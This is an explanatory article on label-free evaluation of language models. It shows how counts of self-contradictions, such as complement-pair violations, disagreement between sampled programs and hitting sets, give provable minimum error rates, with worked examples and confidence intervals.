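# Inconsistency rates as lower bounds on language model error rates

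## What a consistency probe tests when there is no answer key

An inconsistency rate measures how often a language model contradicts itself. Suppose a model answers in one conversation that the Rhine is longer than the Loire, and in another that the Loire is longer than the Rhine. At least one of the two answers is wrong, and anyone can see this without looking up either river. Researchers count these contradictions because the total gives a minimum for the number of wrong answers, even when nobody can check each answer.

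### The oracle problem

The usual way to measure a model's error rate is to ask it a set of questions, for example a thousand, compare each reply with an answer key (the correct answers, which researchers also call labels or ground truth), and divide the number of wrong replies by the number of questions. This works only for questions that the answer key covers. The evaluation of legal deadlines in *Time as Structure* (2026), for instance, had answers known in advance for only seven cases.

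Software testers ran into the same obstacle decades ago. They use the word "oracle" for any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines the problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The problem arises even for a program that computes sines. If the program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), few people could say whether that is right without a second program that they already trust. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and adds that large numerical simulations and compiler-generated code are even harder to check.

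The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the expected output of a language model may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Nobody can mark a forecast, for example, until the outcome is known. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a model's replies shift with small changes of wording and that failures can be sparse, so a tester may need millions of inputs, more than annotators can feasibly mark. Developers who build on a ready-made model usually haven't collected labelled data to train it, so they have none for testing it either. Other questions are too hard for people to mark, such as how good a chess position is when the program evaluating it plays better than any human.

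Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network it is very hard to confirm that a given path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the shortest path from b to a. The tester therefore runs the program in both directions and compares the two lengths. If they differ, the program has a fault, and the tester doesn't need the true distance to find it. Chen and his co-authors wrote a short program with one faulty line and showed that reversing the route, together with running two stretches of it separately, exposes the fault. They also noted that the reversal works only for networks without one-way links, since with such links the two distances may differ even when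 the program is right.

A tester can check the sine program in the same way. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), the tester can compare the outputs for 12 and π − 12 without knowing the correct value. Segura and colleagues record that testers of numerical programs had used such identities before 1998. The 1998 report extended the method to relations other than equality. For example, adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results.

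A single relation can serve any number of automatically generated tests, which makes metamorphic testing attractive when answer keys are scarce. Researchers were late to apply it to natural language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found no paper from before 2018 that met their criteria. They catalogued 191 relations from the 44 papers that did.

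### Probes, violations and two different rates

A *consistency relation* is a condition that the correct answers to two or more linked questions must satisfy together. A *probe* is a group of linked questions and the consistency relation used to check their answers. The *probe set* is the fixed collection of probes that the tester puts to a model. A *violation* is a probe for which the model's answers break the consistency relation. Testing a model this way is *label-free*, meaning that it needs no answer key.

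The relation holds between the correct answers, whatever the model replies. The tester does not know those answers but must know how they are related. Chen and his co-authors, for example, knew that distances in a two-way network are the same in both directions without knowing the distances. A tester who is wrong about the relation will find contradictions where there are none.

The *violation rate* v is the share of probes in the set that are violations. The *error rate* e is the share of individual answers that are wrong. A tester can calculate v from the model's replies alone, but needs an answer key to measure e.

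The denominators also differ, since v is a share of probes and e is a share of answers. Suppose that 12 of 100 probes, each with three questions, are violations. Then v is 12%, and each of those 12 probes contains at least one wrong answer. This doesn't establish that 12% of the model's 300 answers are wrong. To derive a minimum for e, the tester has to account for the number of answers in each probe.

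Published figures are often violation rates, even when they are called something else. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models and report an average failure rate of 18% across 36 relations. Each test compares the outputs for at least two inputs, so the 18% is a share of tests and does not mean that the models got 18% of their answers wrong.

### Four kinds of consistency relation

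The simplest relation requires a model to give the same answer when its input is reworded. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, violated it on a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). GPT-4 answered "neutral" to one version of the input and "entailment" to a paraphrase of it. The two versions mean the same thing, so both answers can't be right, and the test can detect this error without knowing the correct answer. In this case, the researchers could work out that "neutral" was correct, because the question was whether a man was performing, and he might have been playing at home.

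A claim and its negation form a *complement pair*, meaning that exactly one of them is true. A model that accepts both or rejects both has therefore got one wrong. In *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) cite an example from LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

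Current models also show the weakness in the older albatross example. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for negation, mutual exclusivity and consistency. The tests were run on pre-trained models, which have learned to predict the next word but have not yet been trained as assistants. For example, "alcohol" is a sensible way to complete "When driving, it is not safe to drink ___", but it should become unlikely when "not" is removed. Current pre-trained models did poorly across the tests, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain relations. Few people use models in this raw state, so the results do not show how often a finished chatbot would make such mistakes.

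One answer can imply another. If a legal claim reached the tribunal three days after the deadline, it was out of time, so a model that gives the first answer must also give the second to be consistent. *Time as Structure* includes a test of this kind that needs no labels, so that it can go beyond the seven cases with known answers. The test consists of six questions about a single case, including the date of the claim, the deadline, the number of days late and the verdict. It also gives some idea of where a failure lies. On the seven cases, the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 always agreed with its count of days late. The contradictions arose earlier, among the dates and in subtracting one from another.

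Transitivity links at least three answers in a chain. If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z. The survey by Cheng and colleagues has an example from Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have wings?" and no to "Does a magpie have wings?". Any two of these answers could stand together. The contradiction appears only when a tester lays all three side by side, and even then it does not reveal which of them is wrong. (Here the third answer plainly is, but the tester knows that from knowing about magpies.)

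### Questions that people cannot mark

A person could look up the answer to most of these questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to cases where that is impossible. It considers models that might come to reason better than people do, which would make human judgement a poor answer key. Its premise is that people may still be able to recognise when a model's decisions contradict each other, even if they cannot judge each decision on its own.

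They express a consistency relation as a rule in two parts. If the questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P that people can verify, then the unknown correct answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The tester looks for questions that satisfy P but for which the model's answers fail Q. If the search succeeds, the model is wrong on at least one of those questions.

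Their opening example concerns the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning. Nobody in 2023 could say whether that was a good forecast. But a team has to survive the group stage to win, so to be consistent, the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester cannot tell which.

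The first real test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level and estimates each side's chances in any position. When a board has no pawns and neither king can castle, turning or mirroring it doesn't change the game. Fluri and colleagues found positions for which Leela gave sharply different winning chances before and after such a turn. These cases were rare, but they are striking because a beginner can see that the two boards are equivalent, even though no grandmaster could have supplied the correct evaluation of either.

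To test forecasting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict sporting records for a series of future years. A record cannot get worse over time, but the models sometimes predicted a worse record for a later year than for an earlier one.

The third test asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions using the criminal records of real defendants. The model sometimes denied bail to a defendant but granted it when an extra felony was added to the same person's record. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but that inconsistency is much harder to defend.

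The bail test also shows that a low violation rate does not guarantee a low error rate. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers wrote ten altered versions of the criminal record, some better and some worse than the original, so the model made eleven decisions per suspect and 17,160 in all. They found violations for 78 suspects, or 5%, counting a move from "no" to "undecided" as well as one from "no" to "yes". These violations guarantee only that at least 78 of the decisions, or less than 0.5%, were wrong. The true error rate might be far higher. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model seldom contradicted itself because a bail record has few features, which makes a simple rule easy to apply consistently, but they add that decisions made by such a rule need not be legally correct.

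If a model's answers violate a relation that the correct answers satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. Finding no violations doesn't prove that the answers are correct, because wrong answers can agree with one another. Chen and colleagues made the same point about automatic program checkers in a 1998 report. Output that a checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but output that it accepts may be incorrect too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) documents frontier models that often gave the same wrong answer to every variant of a financial question.

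## How a contradiction becomes a minimum error rate

The 78 violations in the bail test showed that at least 78 decisions were wrong. The same reasoning converts any count of violations into an *error floor*, the lowest error rate compatible with the violations observed. For this to work, every consistency relation must be *sound*, meaning that the correct answers satisfy it. Each answer must also belong to only one probe, because otherwise one wrong answer could cause two violations and be counted twice.

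### One wrong answer for each violation

Suppose a tester puts N probes to a model, each with k questions. A violated probe contains at least one wrong answer, since k correct answers would have satisfied the relation. With a violation rate of v, there are vN violated probes. No two of them have an answer in common, so they contain at least vN different wrong answers. The model gave kN answers in all, which means that

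e ≥ vN / kN = v/k

If a model answers both questions in each of 100 complement pairs and contradicts itself on 12 pairs, at least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its minimum error rate is 6%. If the questions came in groups of three instead of pairs, contradictions in 12 of the 100 groups would give a minimum error rate of 12/300, or 4%.

When probes differ in length, the tester adds up the violations and divides by the total number of answers. For example, if 100 pairs of questions produce 12 violations and 50 three-question probes produce 6, the minimum error rate is 18/350, or about 5.1%.

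Adding a question to every probe therefore lowers the floor unless the extra question exposes enough additional violations to offset the larger k. Because v cannot exceed 100%, the floor cannot exceed 1/k.

A violated complement pair contains exactly one wrong answer. Any further errors must come from *flips*, in which the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Both answers in a flip are wrong, but they don't contradict each other. If the model in the example also flipped 5 of the other 88 pairs, it would have 22 wrong answers and an error rate of 11%, but the floor would stay at 6%.

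### What the percentage counts

The tester can compute several percentages from the 12 contradictions, depending on what they count. Suppose the model accepted both claims in 7 of the pairs and rejected both in 5.

| What is counted | Minimum | Out of | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 200 answers | 6% |
| Pairs with a wrong answer | 12 | 100 pairs | 12% |
| False claims accepted | 7 | 100 false claims | 7% |
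| True claims rejected | 5 | 100 true claims | 5% |

All four figures are correct, but only the 6% is a lower bound on e. The last two rows are possible because each pair contains exactly one true and one false claim, so the tester knows that there are 100 false claims without knowing which they are.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measure error as a share of false claims because they study one model checking another, and that check fails when both models accept the same false claim. In their worked example, two models each judge 100 complement pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. These 6 double contradictions can be detected without an answer key, so they show that the models share an error on at least 6% of false claims, while the true rate is 10%.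 The same 6 pairs would show only that each model is wrong on at least 3% of its 200 answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also prove that the answers alone cannot establish a higher minimum. The proof considers every possible answer key. If both models accept both claims of a pair, they share an error whichever claim is false. For any other pair, at least one possible answer key gives them no shared error. For example, if both models accept only the same claim, that claim may be true. Using such a key for each of these pairs leaves exactly the 6 shared errors already counted. To get a higher minimum, the tester would have to assume something about which claims are true.

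The argument also applies to a single model. In the 88 pairs where the model accepted one claim and rejected the other, the accepted claim may always have been the true one. The model would then have exactly 12 wrong answers out of 200, so 6% is the highest lower bound on its error rate that we can infer from the 12 contradictions.

### Several answers to one question

A tester can often prove more than one error per probe when all the questions have the same correct answer. Suppose a tester words one question in ten ways, and the model answers "the Rhine" six times, "the Loire" three times and "the Rhône" once. At most one of these rivers can be correct. If it is the Rhine, four of the ten answers are wrong. If the Rhine is incorrect, at least seven are wrong. The model has therefore made at least four errors.

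In general, if the largest group of identical answers to m rewordings has g members, then

wrong answers ≥ m − g

Treating the largest group of identical answers as correct gives the lowest possible error count, even if those answers are wrong. Answers count as identical if they mean the same thing, as "the Rhine" and "the River Rhine" do.

The v/k rule would give only one error among these ten answers, for a floor of 10% instead of 40%. The difference is usually smaller over a whole probe set, because most questions produce little disagreement. For example, a probe set might have 50 questions with five wordings each. If the model's answers all agree on 40 questions, split four to one on 6, and split three to two on 4, the largest-group rule gives at least 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 14 wrong answers out of 250, or 5.6%. The v/k rule gives 10, or 4%.

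The number of possible answers limits how high the minimum error rate can be. If the model can only say yes or no, the more common answer always makes up at least half of its answers, so the minimum cannot exceed 50%. With open-ended questions, the minimum can come close to 100%, because if the model gives ten different answers to one question, at least nine are wrong.

### Two programs for the same task

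A model that writes code can produce different programs for the same task. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use these differences to find a lower bound on the model's error rate. They run two of the programs on the same input. The task has one correct output for each input, so if the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong on that input.

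Their theorem relates two probabilities for a given task:

- the error E is the probability that a program sampled from the model gives the wrong output on a typical input, drawn at random;
- the disagreement I, which they call incoherence, is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input.

The theorem states that I ≤ 2E. The extended version of the paper (2025) contains the proof, which is short. Let A be the event that the first program's output is wrong, and B the event that the second program's output is wrong. If neither A nor B happens, both outputs equal the correct output and therefore equal each other. The programs can disagree only when A or B happens, so

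I ≤ P(A or B)

The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound. The sum may be too large, because it counts the cases where both events happen twice, but it cannot be too small:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Both programs come from the same model and the same task, so each is wrong with probability E. The right-hand side is therefore 2E, which gives I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

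For example, if two sampled programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong on at least 10% of inputs on average. This is the v/k rule with k = 2, restated for probabilities. If a model makes no errors on a task, its programs never disagree, so any disagreement means that at least one program is wrong. In tests of 16 models, the average error was roughly four to five times the minimum given by this rule.

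Programmers usually want a program that is right on every input, which is a stricter standard. Valentin and colleagues work mainly with typical inputs because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all inputs. But the same proof also shows that the probability that two programs differ on at least one input is at most twice the probability that a program is wrong on at least one input.

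Cover and Hart published the factor of two in 1967 for the problem of predicting an outcome from a single earlier observation. *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) gives a proof that also covers numerical answers. The distance between two answers is at most the sum of their distances from the correct value, so two sampled answers are, on average, at most twice as far apart as a single answer is from the correct value. If a model's estimates of a river's length differ from each other by 40 km on average, they must be off by at least 20 km on average.

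### A higher floor for independent samples

The union bound doesn't use the fact that the two programs are independent. Using it gives a higher floor. Take a single input, for which the model produces the correct output with probability 1 − E. Two independent samples are both correct with probability (1 − E)². They might also agree on a wrong output, so the probability that they agree, which is 1 − I, is at least (1 − E)²:

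1 − I ≥ (1 − E)²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

E ≥ 1 − √(1 − I)

At I = 0.5, this lower bound is 0.29, compared with 0.25 from the union bound. The gap between them is negligible when disagreement is rare and grows large as disagreement becomes common.

| Disagreement I | Floor I/2 | Floor 1 − √(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 29% |
| 90% | 45% | 68% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

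The last row shows how assuming independence raises the minimum error rate. If two samples never agree, the union bound still allows for one of them always being right. This is impossible for independent samples from the same model, because if the model were correct even 10% of the time, both samples would be correct 1% of the time, and they would then agree. A model whose independent samples never agree must therefore always be wrong.

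The formula also holds for averages over many inputs, even if the error rate differs between them, because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality). If the model is right 90% of the time on one input and 50% of the time on another, two samples for the same input are both correct with an average probability of 53%, while the square of the average success rate is 49%. Using the smaller number can only lower the calculated minimum error rate, so the bound remains valid.

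A question with few possible answers allows a higher floor still, because wrong answers then coincide more often. With L possible answers, the wrong ones share a total probability of E among L − 1 options. Two samples agree on a wrong answer least often when that probability is spread evenly, and even then they do so with probability E²/(L − 1). Including this term gives

E ≥ ((L − 1)/L) × (1 − √(1 − L × I/(L − 1)))

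*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of how well eavesdroppers can recognise web pages from encrypted traffic, uses a formula of this form that goes back to Cover and Hart. At I = 0.5, the minimum error rate rises from 29% to 32% with four possible answers, and to 50% with two. As the number of possible answers, L, grows, the formula approaches 1 − √(1 − I).

In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake derived the two-answer case for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). They trained two classifiers on separate samples of data and compared their outputs on unlabelled items. With two possible answers, the classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If a classifier trained this way has probability E of being wrong on an item, the two disagree on that item with probability 2E(1 − E). For a disagreement rate of 32%, solving for E gives a floor of 20%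 on the error rate, compared with 16% from halving the disagreement rate.

The largest-group rule can be compared with these formulas directly. Suppose a model answers "the Rhine" with probability 60%, "the Loire" with 30% and "the Rhône" with 10%. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) writes the disagreement between two independent draws as a sum over the possible answers, each term being the probability of an answer times the probability of not getting it:

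I = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

The union bound then gives a floor of 27%, and the square-root formula gives 32%. The largest-group rule gives 40%, since at most one answer is correct and none has a probability above 60%. When the probabilities are known, the largest-group floor is never lower than the other two. But estimating those probabilities takes many samples of each question, while the inconsistency rate I can be estimated from two samples of each of many questions.

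The square-root formula fails when the answers are not independent samples from the same source. A model that answers "yes" to everything, for example, accepts both claims of every complement pair, so it contradicts itself 100% of the time, yet exactly half of its answers are correct. The v/k rule correctly gives a minimum error rate of 50%. The square-root formula would give 100%, which is wrong because the two claims are different questions with different correct answers. Independence can also fail when the model sees its first answer before giving its second. The v/k rule holds in both cases because it assumes only that each violated probe contains at least one wrong answer.

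### Two different models

A tester can also compare two different models on the same questions. Their error rates, e₁ and e₂, may differ, so the union bound no longer simplifies to twice a single rate. With D for the share of questions on which their answers differ, it gives

D ≤ e₁ + e₂

AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) states this inequality for image classifiers and similar programs. If two models disagree on 30% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one is 15% or more. The disagreement doesn't show which model has the higher rate, and one could be perfect while the other is wrong on 30%. If the tester knows from other evidence that one model's error rate on these questions is at most 5%, the other's must be at least 25%.

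The result also applies to people. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites disagreement rates of 20% or higher among human experts. If two experts differ on 20% of a set of questions, at least one is wrong on 10% or more, so an answer key that relied on that expert would contain those errors. The bound assumes that every question has a correct answer. According to the paper, logical consistency cannot establish whether one exists, which matters for questions about human values.

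The total disagreement rate can't test some standards. Suppose graders must be right at least half the time. Two graders who are each wrong on half of the questions could disagree on every question, so even D = 100% wouldn't show that either was below the standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses more detailed counts. In its example, two graders compare pairs of chatbot replies and choose the first reply, the second or a tie, which gives nine possible combinations of grades. The standard requires each grader to be right at least half the time for each of the three possible correct answers.

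The method then considers every way the correct grades could be divided among the three types. For 25 comparisons, there are 351 ways. If at least one grader must miss the standard under every division, then at least one has missed it, whatever the true answers are. Like the error floor, this method proves a failure only if there would be one even under the answer key most favourable to the models.

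### Allowing for chance

In the example of the 100 pairs, at least 12 of the 200 recorded answers are wrong, and that bound needs no confidence interval. But a tester usually wants to know about questions beyond those on the list, and a different 100 pairs might have produced 8 contradictions, or 17.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The 6% floor applies to the answers in the test. To get a floor for the larger population, the tester has to replace the observed violation rate with the lower end of its confidence interval.

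The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians have used since 1934, suits this purpose because it is calculated from the exact probabilities of each possible count. For 12 contradictions in 100 pairs, its lower limit is the violation rate at which 12 or more contradictions would occur only 2.5% of the time. That rate is 6.4%. Dividing by two answers per pair gives an error floor of 3.2% for the larger population. (The 2.5% comes from the usual 95% interval, which leaves an equal chance of error at each end. A tester who needs only the lower limit can put the whole 5% there, which raises the floor to 3.5%.)

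Evaluators more often use an approximation based on the bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known error rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The approximation can also give impossible limits. For 2 contradictions in 100 pairs, its lower limit is below zero, whereas the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 0.24%. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is positive whenever there is at least one contradiction.

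Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For 12 contradictions in 100 pairs, the Wilson interval gives a floor of 3.5% instead of 3.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is still better for a floor meant as a guarantee, since it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval does so only approximately. Gorbett and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval for their floor on shared error.

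Valentin and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is cruder but makes it easy to plan a test. To estimate a rate to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing it, a tester needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent comparisons. A margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738. If the programs then disagree in half of those comparisons, the tester can take 45% as the lower limit for I. The union bound gives an error floor of 22.5%, and the square-root formula gives about 26%.

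Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for small tests. With 100 pairs, the margin is 13.6 points, which is more than the observed contradiction rate of 12%, so it gives no floor. With 1,000 pairs and 120 contradictions, it gives a floor of 3.9%, compared with about 5% from Clopper–Pearson. Detecting disagreement takes far fewer comparisons. If two programs disagree at least 5% of the time, 59 independent comparisons have a 95% chance of revealing at least one disagreement.

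These formulas require independent draws, which testers don't always have. To save money, Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task and reused them across a thousand inputs. A thousand comparisons among the same ten programs give a good measure of how often those programs disagree, but a weaker estimate for the other programs the model might have written. Their procedure also picked both programs in each comparison at random from the ten, so about one comparison in ten compared a program with itself and could show no disagreement. This lowers the measured disagreement and therefore the minimum error rate calculated from it.

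Each complement pair counts as one independent draw, so the sample size in the example is 100, even though there are 200 answers. The effective sample size is smaller if the pairs come in clusters. Ten pairs about the same passage, for example, tend to succeed or fail together because the model either understands the passage or doesn't. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring clusters produces misleading intervals, and that the standard correction for clustering also fails in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. A simpler remedy is to pick one pair at random from each passage.

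The floor applies to the larger population from which the tester randomly drew the probes, with the model and its settings unchanged. If the tester drew the 100 pairs from a list of rivers with nearly equal lengths, the 3.2% floor applies to close comparisons, and the model's error rate on rivers of very different lengths could be lower.

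## Counting errors when probes share answers

Suppose a model says that the Rhine is 123 km long. It also answers "yes" to ten questions asking whether the Rhine is longer than 200 km, 300 km, and so on up to 1,100 km. All ten answers contradict the stated length, so a tester who pairs the length with each of them finds ten violations. But the Rhine is about 1,230 km long, so the only wrong answer of the eleven is the stated length, where the model dropped a zero.

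Counting one error for each violation would give ten errors among eleven answers. The v/k rule, which assumes that no two probes share an answer, would give a minimum error rate of 50%, while the true rate is 9%.

People who clean databases have the same problem. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses a table of five airports, four of them in Key West, Florida. Airports in the same town must have the same country and continent, and airports in the same country must have the same continent. One version has three altered entries in two records, for example "USA" where other records have "US". Five pairs of records conflict, but deleting the two altered records removes every conflict.

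### The nearest consistent set

If every consistency relation is sound, the correct answers satisfy all of them at once. The answer key is therefore one of the fully consistent sets of answers, although the tester doesn't know which one. Turning the model's answers into the answer key would mean changing every wrong answer and no others. This can't take fewer changes than turning them into the nearest consistent set, which is the one that differs from them on the fewest questions. So

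wrong answers ≥ fewest changes that make all the answers consistent

In symbols, let a be the model's answers, t the correct answers and C the collection of all consistent sets. Let d(a, c) be the number of questions on which a and c differ. Since t belongs to C,

d(a, t) ≥ the smallest d(a, c) for any c in C

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of answers gives a lower bound on e. In the Rhine example, correcting the length alone makes all eleven answers consistent, so the minimum number of errors is one and the lower bound is 1/11, or about 9%.

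The largest-group rule for reworded questions is a special case. Answers to reworded questions are consistent when they all agree, so the nearest consistent set keeps the largest group of matching answers and changes the rest to match.

The relations alone cannot support a higher floor than this distance, because the nearest consistent set may itself be the answer key.

### Disjoint violations, hitting sets and distance

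Finding the nearest consistent set of answers can be slow, so a tester may instead compute a weaker lower bound from only the list of violated probes.

The weakest lower bound is the largest number of *disjoint* violated probes that the tester could pick out, meaning violated probes that share no answers with each other. As in the v/k rule, each of these probes proves a separate error, so if there are p of them, the model has made at least p errors.

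A *hitting set* is a set of answers that includes at least one answer from every violated probe. The wrong answers form a hitting set, because every violated probe contains at least one of them. The number of errors is therefore at least h, the size of the smallest hitting set.

Writing d for the distance to the nearest consistent set, the floors always come in the same order:

p ≤ h ≤ d ≤ number of wrong answers

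Jabbour, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *On the Measure of the Conflicts*, prove a version of p ≤ h for collections of logical statements. Disjoint contradictions share no statements, so a hitting set needs a different member for each. The inequality h ≤ d holds because a violated probe stays violated until at least one of its answers changes. Making all the answers consistent therefore requires changing at least one answer in every violated probe, so the changed answers form a hitting set.

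An example from Jabbour and colleagues, put into everyday terms, shows why overlap matters. A witness says that it rained, that it did not rain, and that it rained and was windy. This testimony contains two contradictions, but withdrawing "it did not rain" resolves both. A witness who contradicts himself once about the rain and once about the time of day also produces two contradictions, but he has to withdraw two statements to resolve them.

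The lower bounds can differ even in small cases. Suppose a model gives three different answers, X, Y and Z, to three wordings of one question. The tester compares every pair, and all three pairs are violations. Any two of the pairs share an answer, so p = 1. No single answer belongs to all three pairs, so h = 2. Making the answers agree takes two changes, so d = 2.

Now suppose the model answers four wordings of a yes/no question with 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 means yes, and the tester compares only neighbouring wordings. The only violation is between the second and third answers, so p and h are both 1. But changing either of those answers creates a new violation. If the second becomes 0, for example, it no longer agrees with the first. All four answers have to be the same, which takes two changes, so d = 2.

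| Example | Violations | Disjoint violations (p) | Smallest hitting set (h) | Distance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhine's length and ten further answers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three wordings answered X, Y, Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Four wordings answered 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the raw number of violations is too high to be a lower bound on errors, and in the last row it is lower than it could be. The shortfall can be far larger than in that row. For example, if a model answers 100 wordings of the same question with fifty 1s followed by fifty 0s, comparing neighbouring answers gives one violation in 99 probes, yet at least 50 of the answers are wrong.

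The hitting set gives a low figure here because the probes imply relations that the tester never checked directly. If the first answer must equal the second and the second must equal the third, the first must also equal the third. Comparing all six pairs of the four wordings gives four violations. The smallest set that includes an answer from each violating pair contains two answers, which matches d.

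Logicians have a general form of this result. A *minimal inconsistent subset* is a group of statements that cannot all be true, but could be if any one were removed. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2021), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, state a theorem that they trace to work from 1987 and 2008: removing a set of statements restores consistency, with nothing removed needlessly, exactly when that set is a minimal hitting set of all the minimal inconsistent subsets. So h equals d once the tester has listed every minimal inconsistent subset of the answers, including those that no single probe covers.

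### Computing the distance with MaxSAT

A satisfiability solver is a program that searches for a way to assign true or false to each statement in a list so that a set of constraints all hold. If the constraints conflict, a MaxSAT solver searches for the assignment that satisfies as many as possible. When the constraints have weights, it minimises the total weight of those it breaks.

To compute d for yes/no questions, the tester enters the consistency relations as compulsory constraints and each of the model's answers as an optional constraint with a weight of 1. Then d is the smallest number of answers that an assignment can break while satisfying every compulsory constraint. In the example with four wordings, the compulsory constraints force all four values to be equal. Setting them all to 1 or all to 0 breaks two answers, so d is 2.

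*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used a MaxSAT solver to repair the answers of a model, Macaw, instead of counting its errors. The data contained 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, and 2,612 constraints such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Each answer had a weight based on Macaw's confidence in it. For example, Macaw accepted both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

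By the end of the test, the repairs had raised the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. The repairs probably helped this much largely because Macaw's mistakes were mostly false statements it accepted. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but nearly half of everything it accepted was false, including "a poodle is a bathroom". A false claim like this tends to conflict with several true ones, which makes the solver less likely to reject a true answer when it resolves the conflict.

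The solver sometimes rejects the correct answer. For example, Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this because other answers, such as that rats catch mice and have tails, each weakly suggested that it was one.

The number of answers that BeliefBank changed is not a lower bound on the number of errors either. Some of its constraints had exceptions, and the solver minimised the lost weight, not the number of changes. It would change three answers with weights of 0.2 rather than one with a weight of 0.9, even if a single error could explain the contradiction.

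With sound relations and equal weights, the number of changes is a valid lower bound on the number of errors, but the repair may change answers that were correct. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, study this problem for questions about whether two records refer to the same thing. They treat consistent sets of answers as the valid messages of an error-correcting code, and repair the answers by finding the nearest valid message.

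Suppose A, B and C are three citations of the same paper. The model correctly matches A with B and A with C, but says that B and C are different papers. Changing any one of the three answers restores consistency. Changing the answer about B and C corrects the error, but changing either of the others leaves two wrong answers. By the formula that Gui and Shen derive, choosing among the three changes at random gives an average of 4/3 wrong answers, which is worse than the original single error. The lower bound of one error still equals the number of errors the model made.

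They also tested a method that takes less computation. It accepts answers one after another and skips any question that earlier answers already settle. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024, was wrong on 6.6% of 62,423 pairs of citations that referred to the same paper. With the pairs in random order, each wrong answer led on average to 2.31 wrong final decisions. About 15% of the final decisions were therefore wrong, although they were all consistent with one another.

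### Cheaper floors that stay valid

Computing d is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Finding the smallest hitting set and finding the largest collection of disjoint violated probes are also NP-hard. Many probe sets are easier than the worst case because they split into clusters with no probe in common, such as questions about rivers and questions about birds. The tester can compute d for each cluster separately and add the results.

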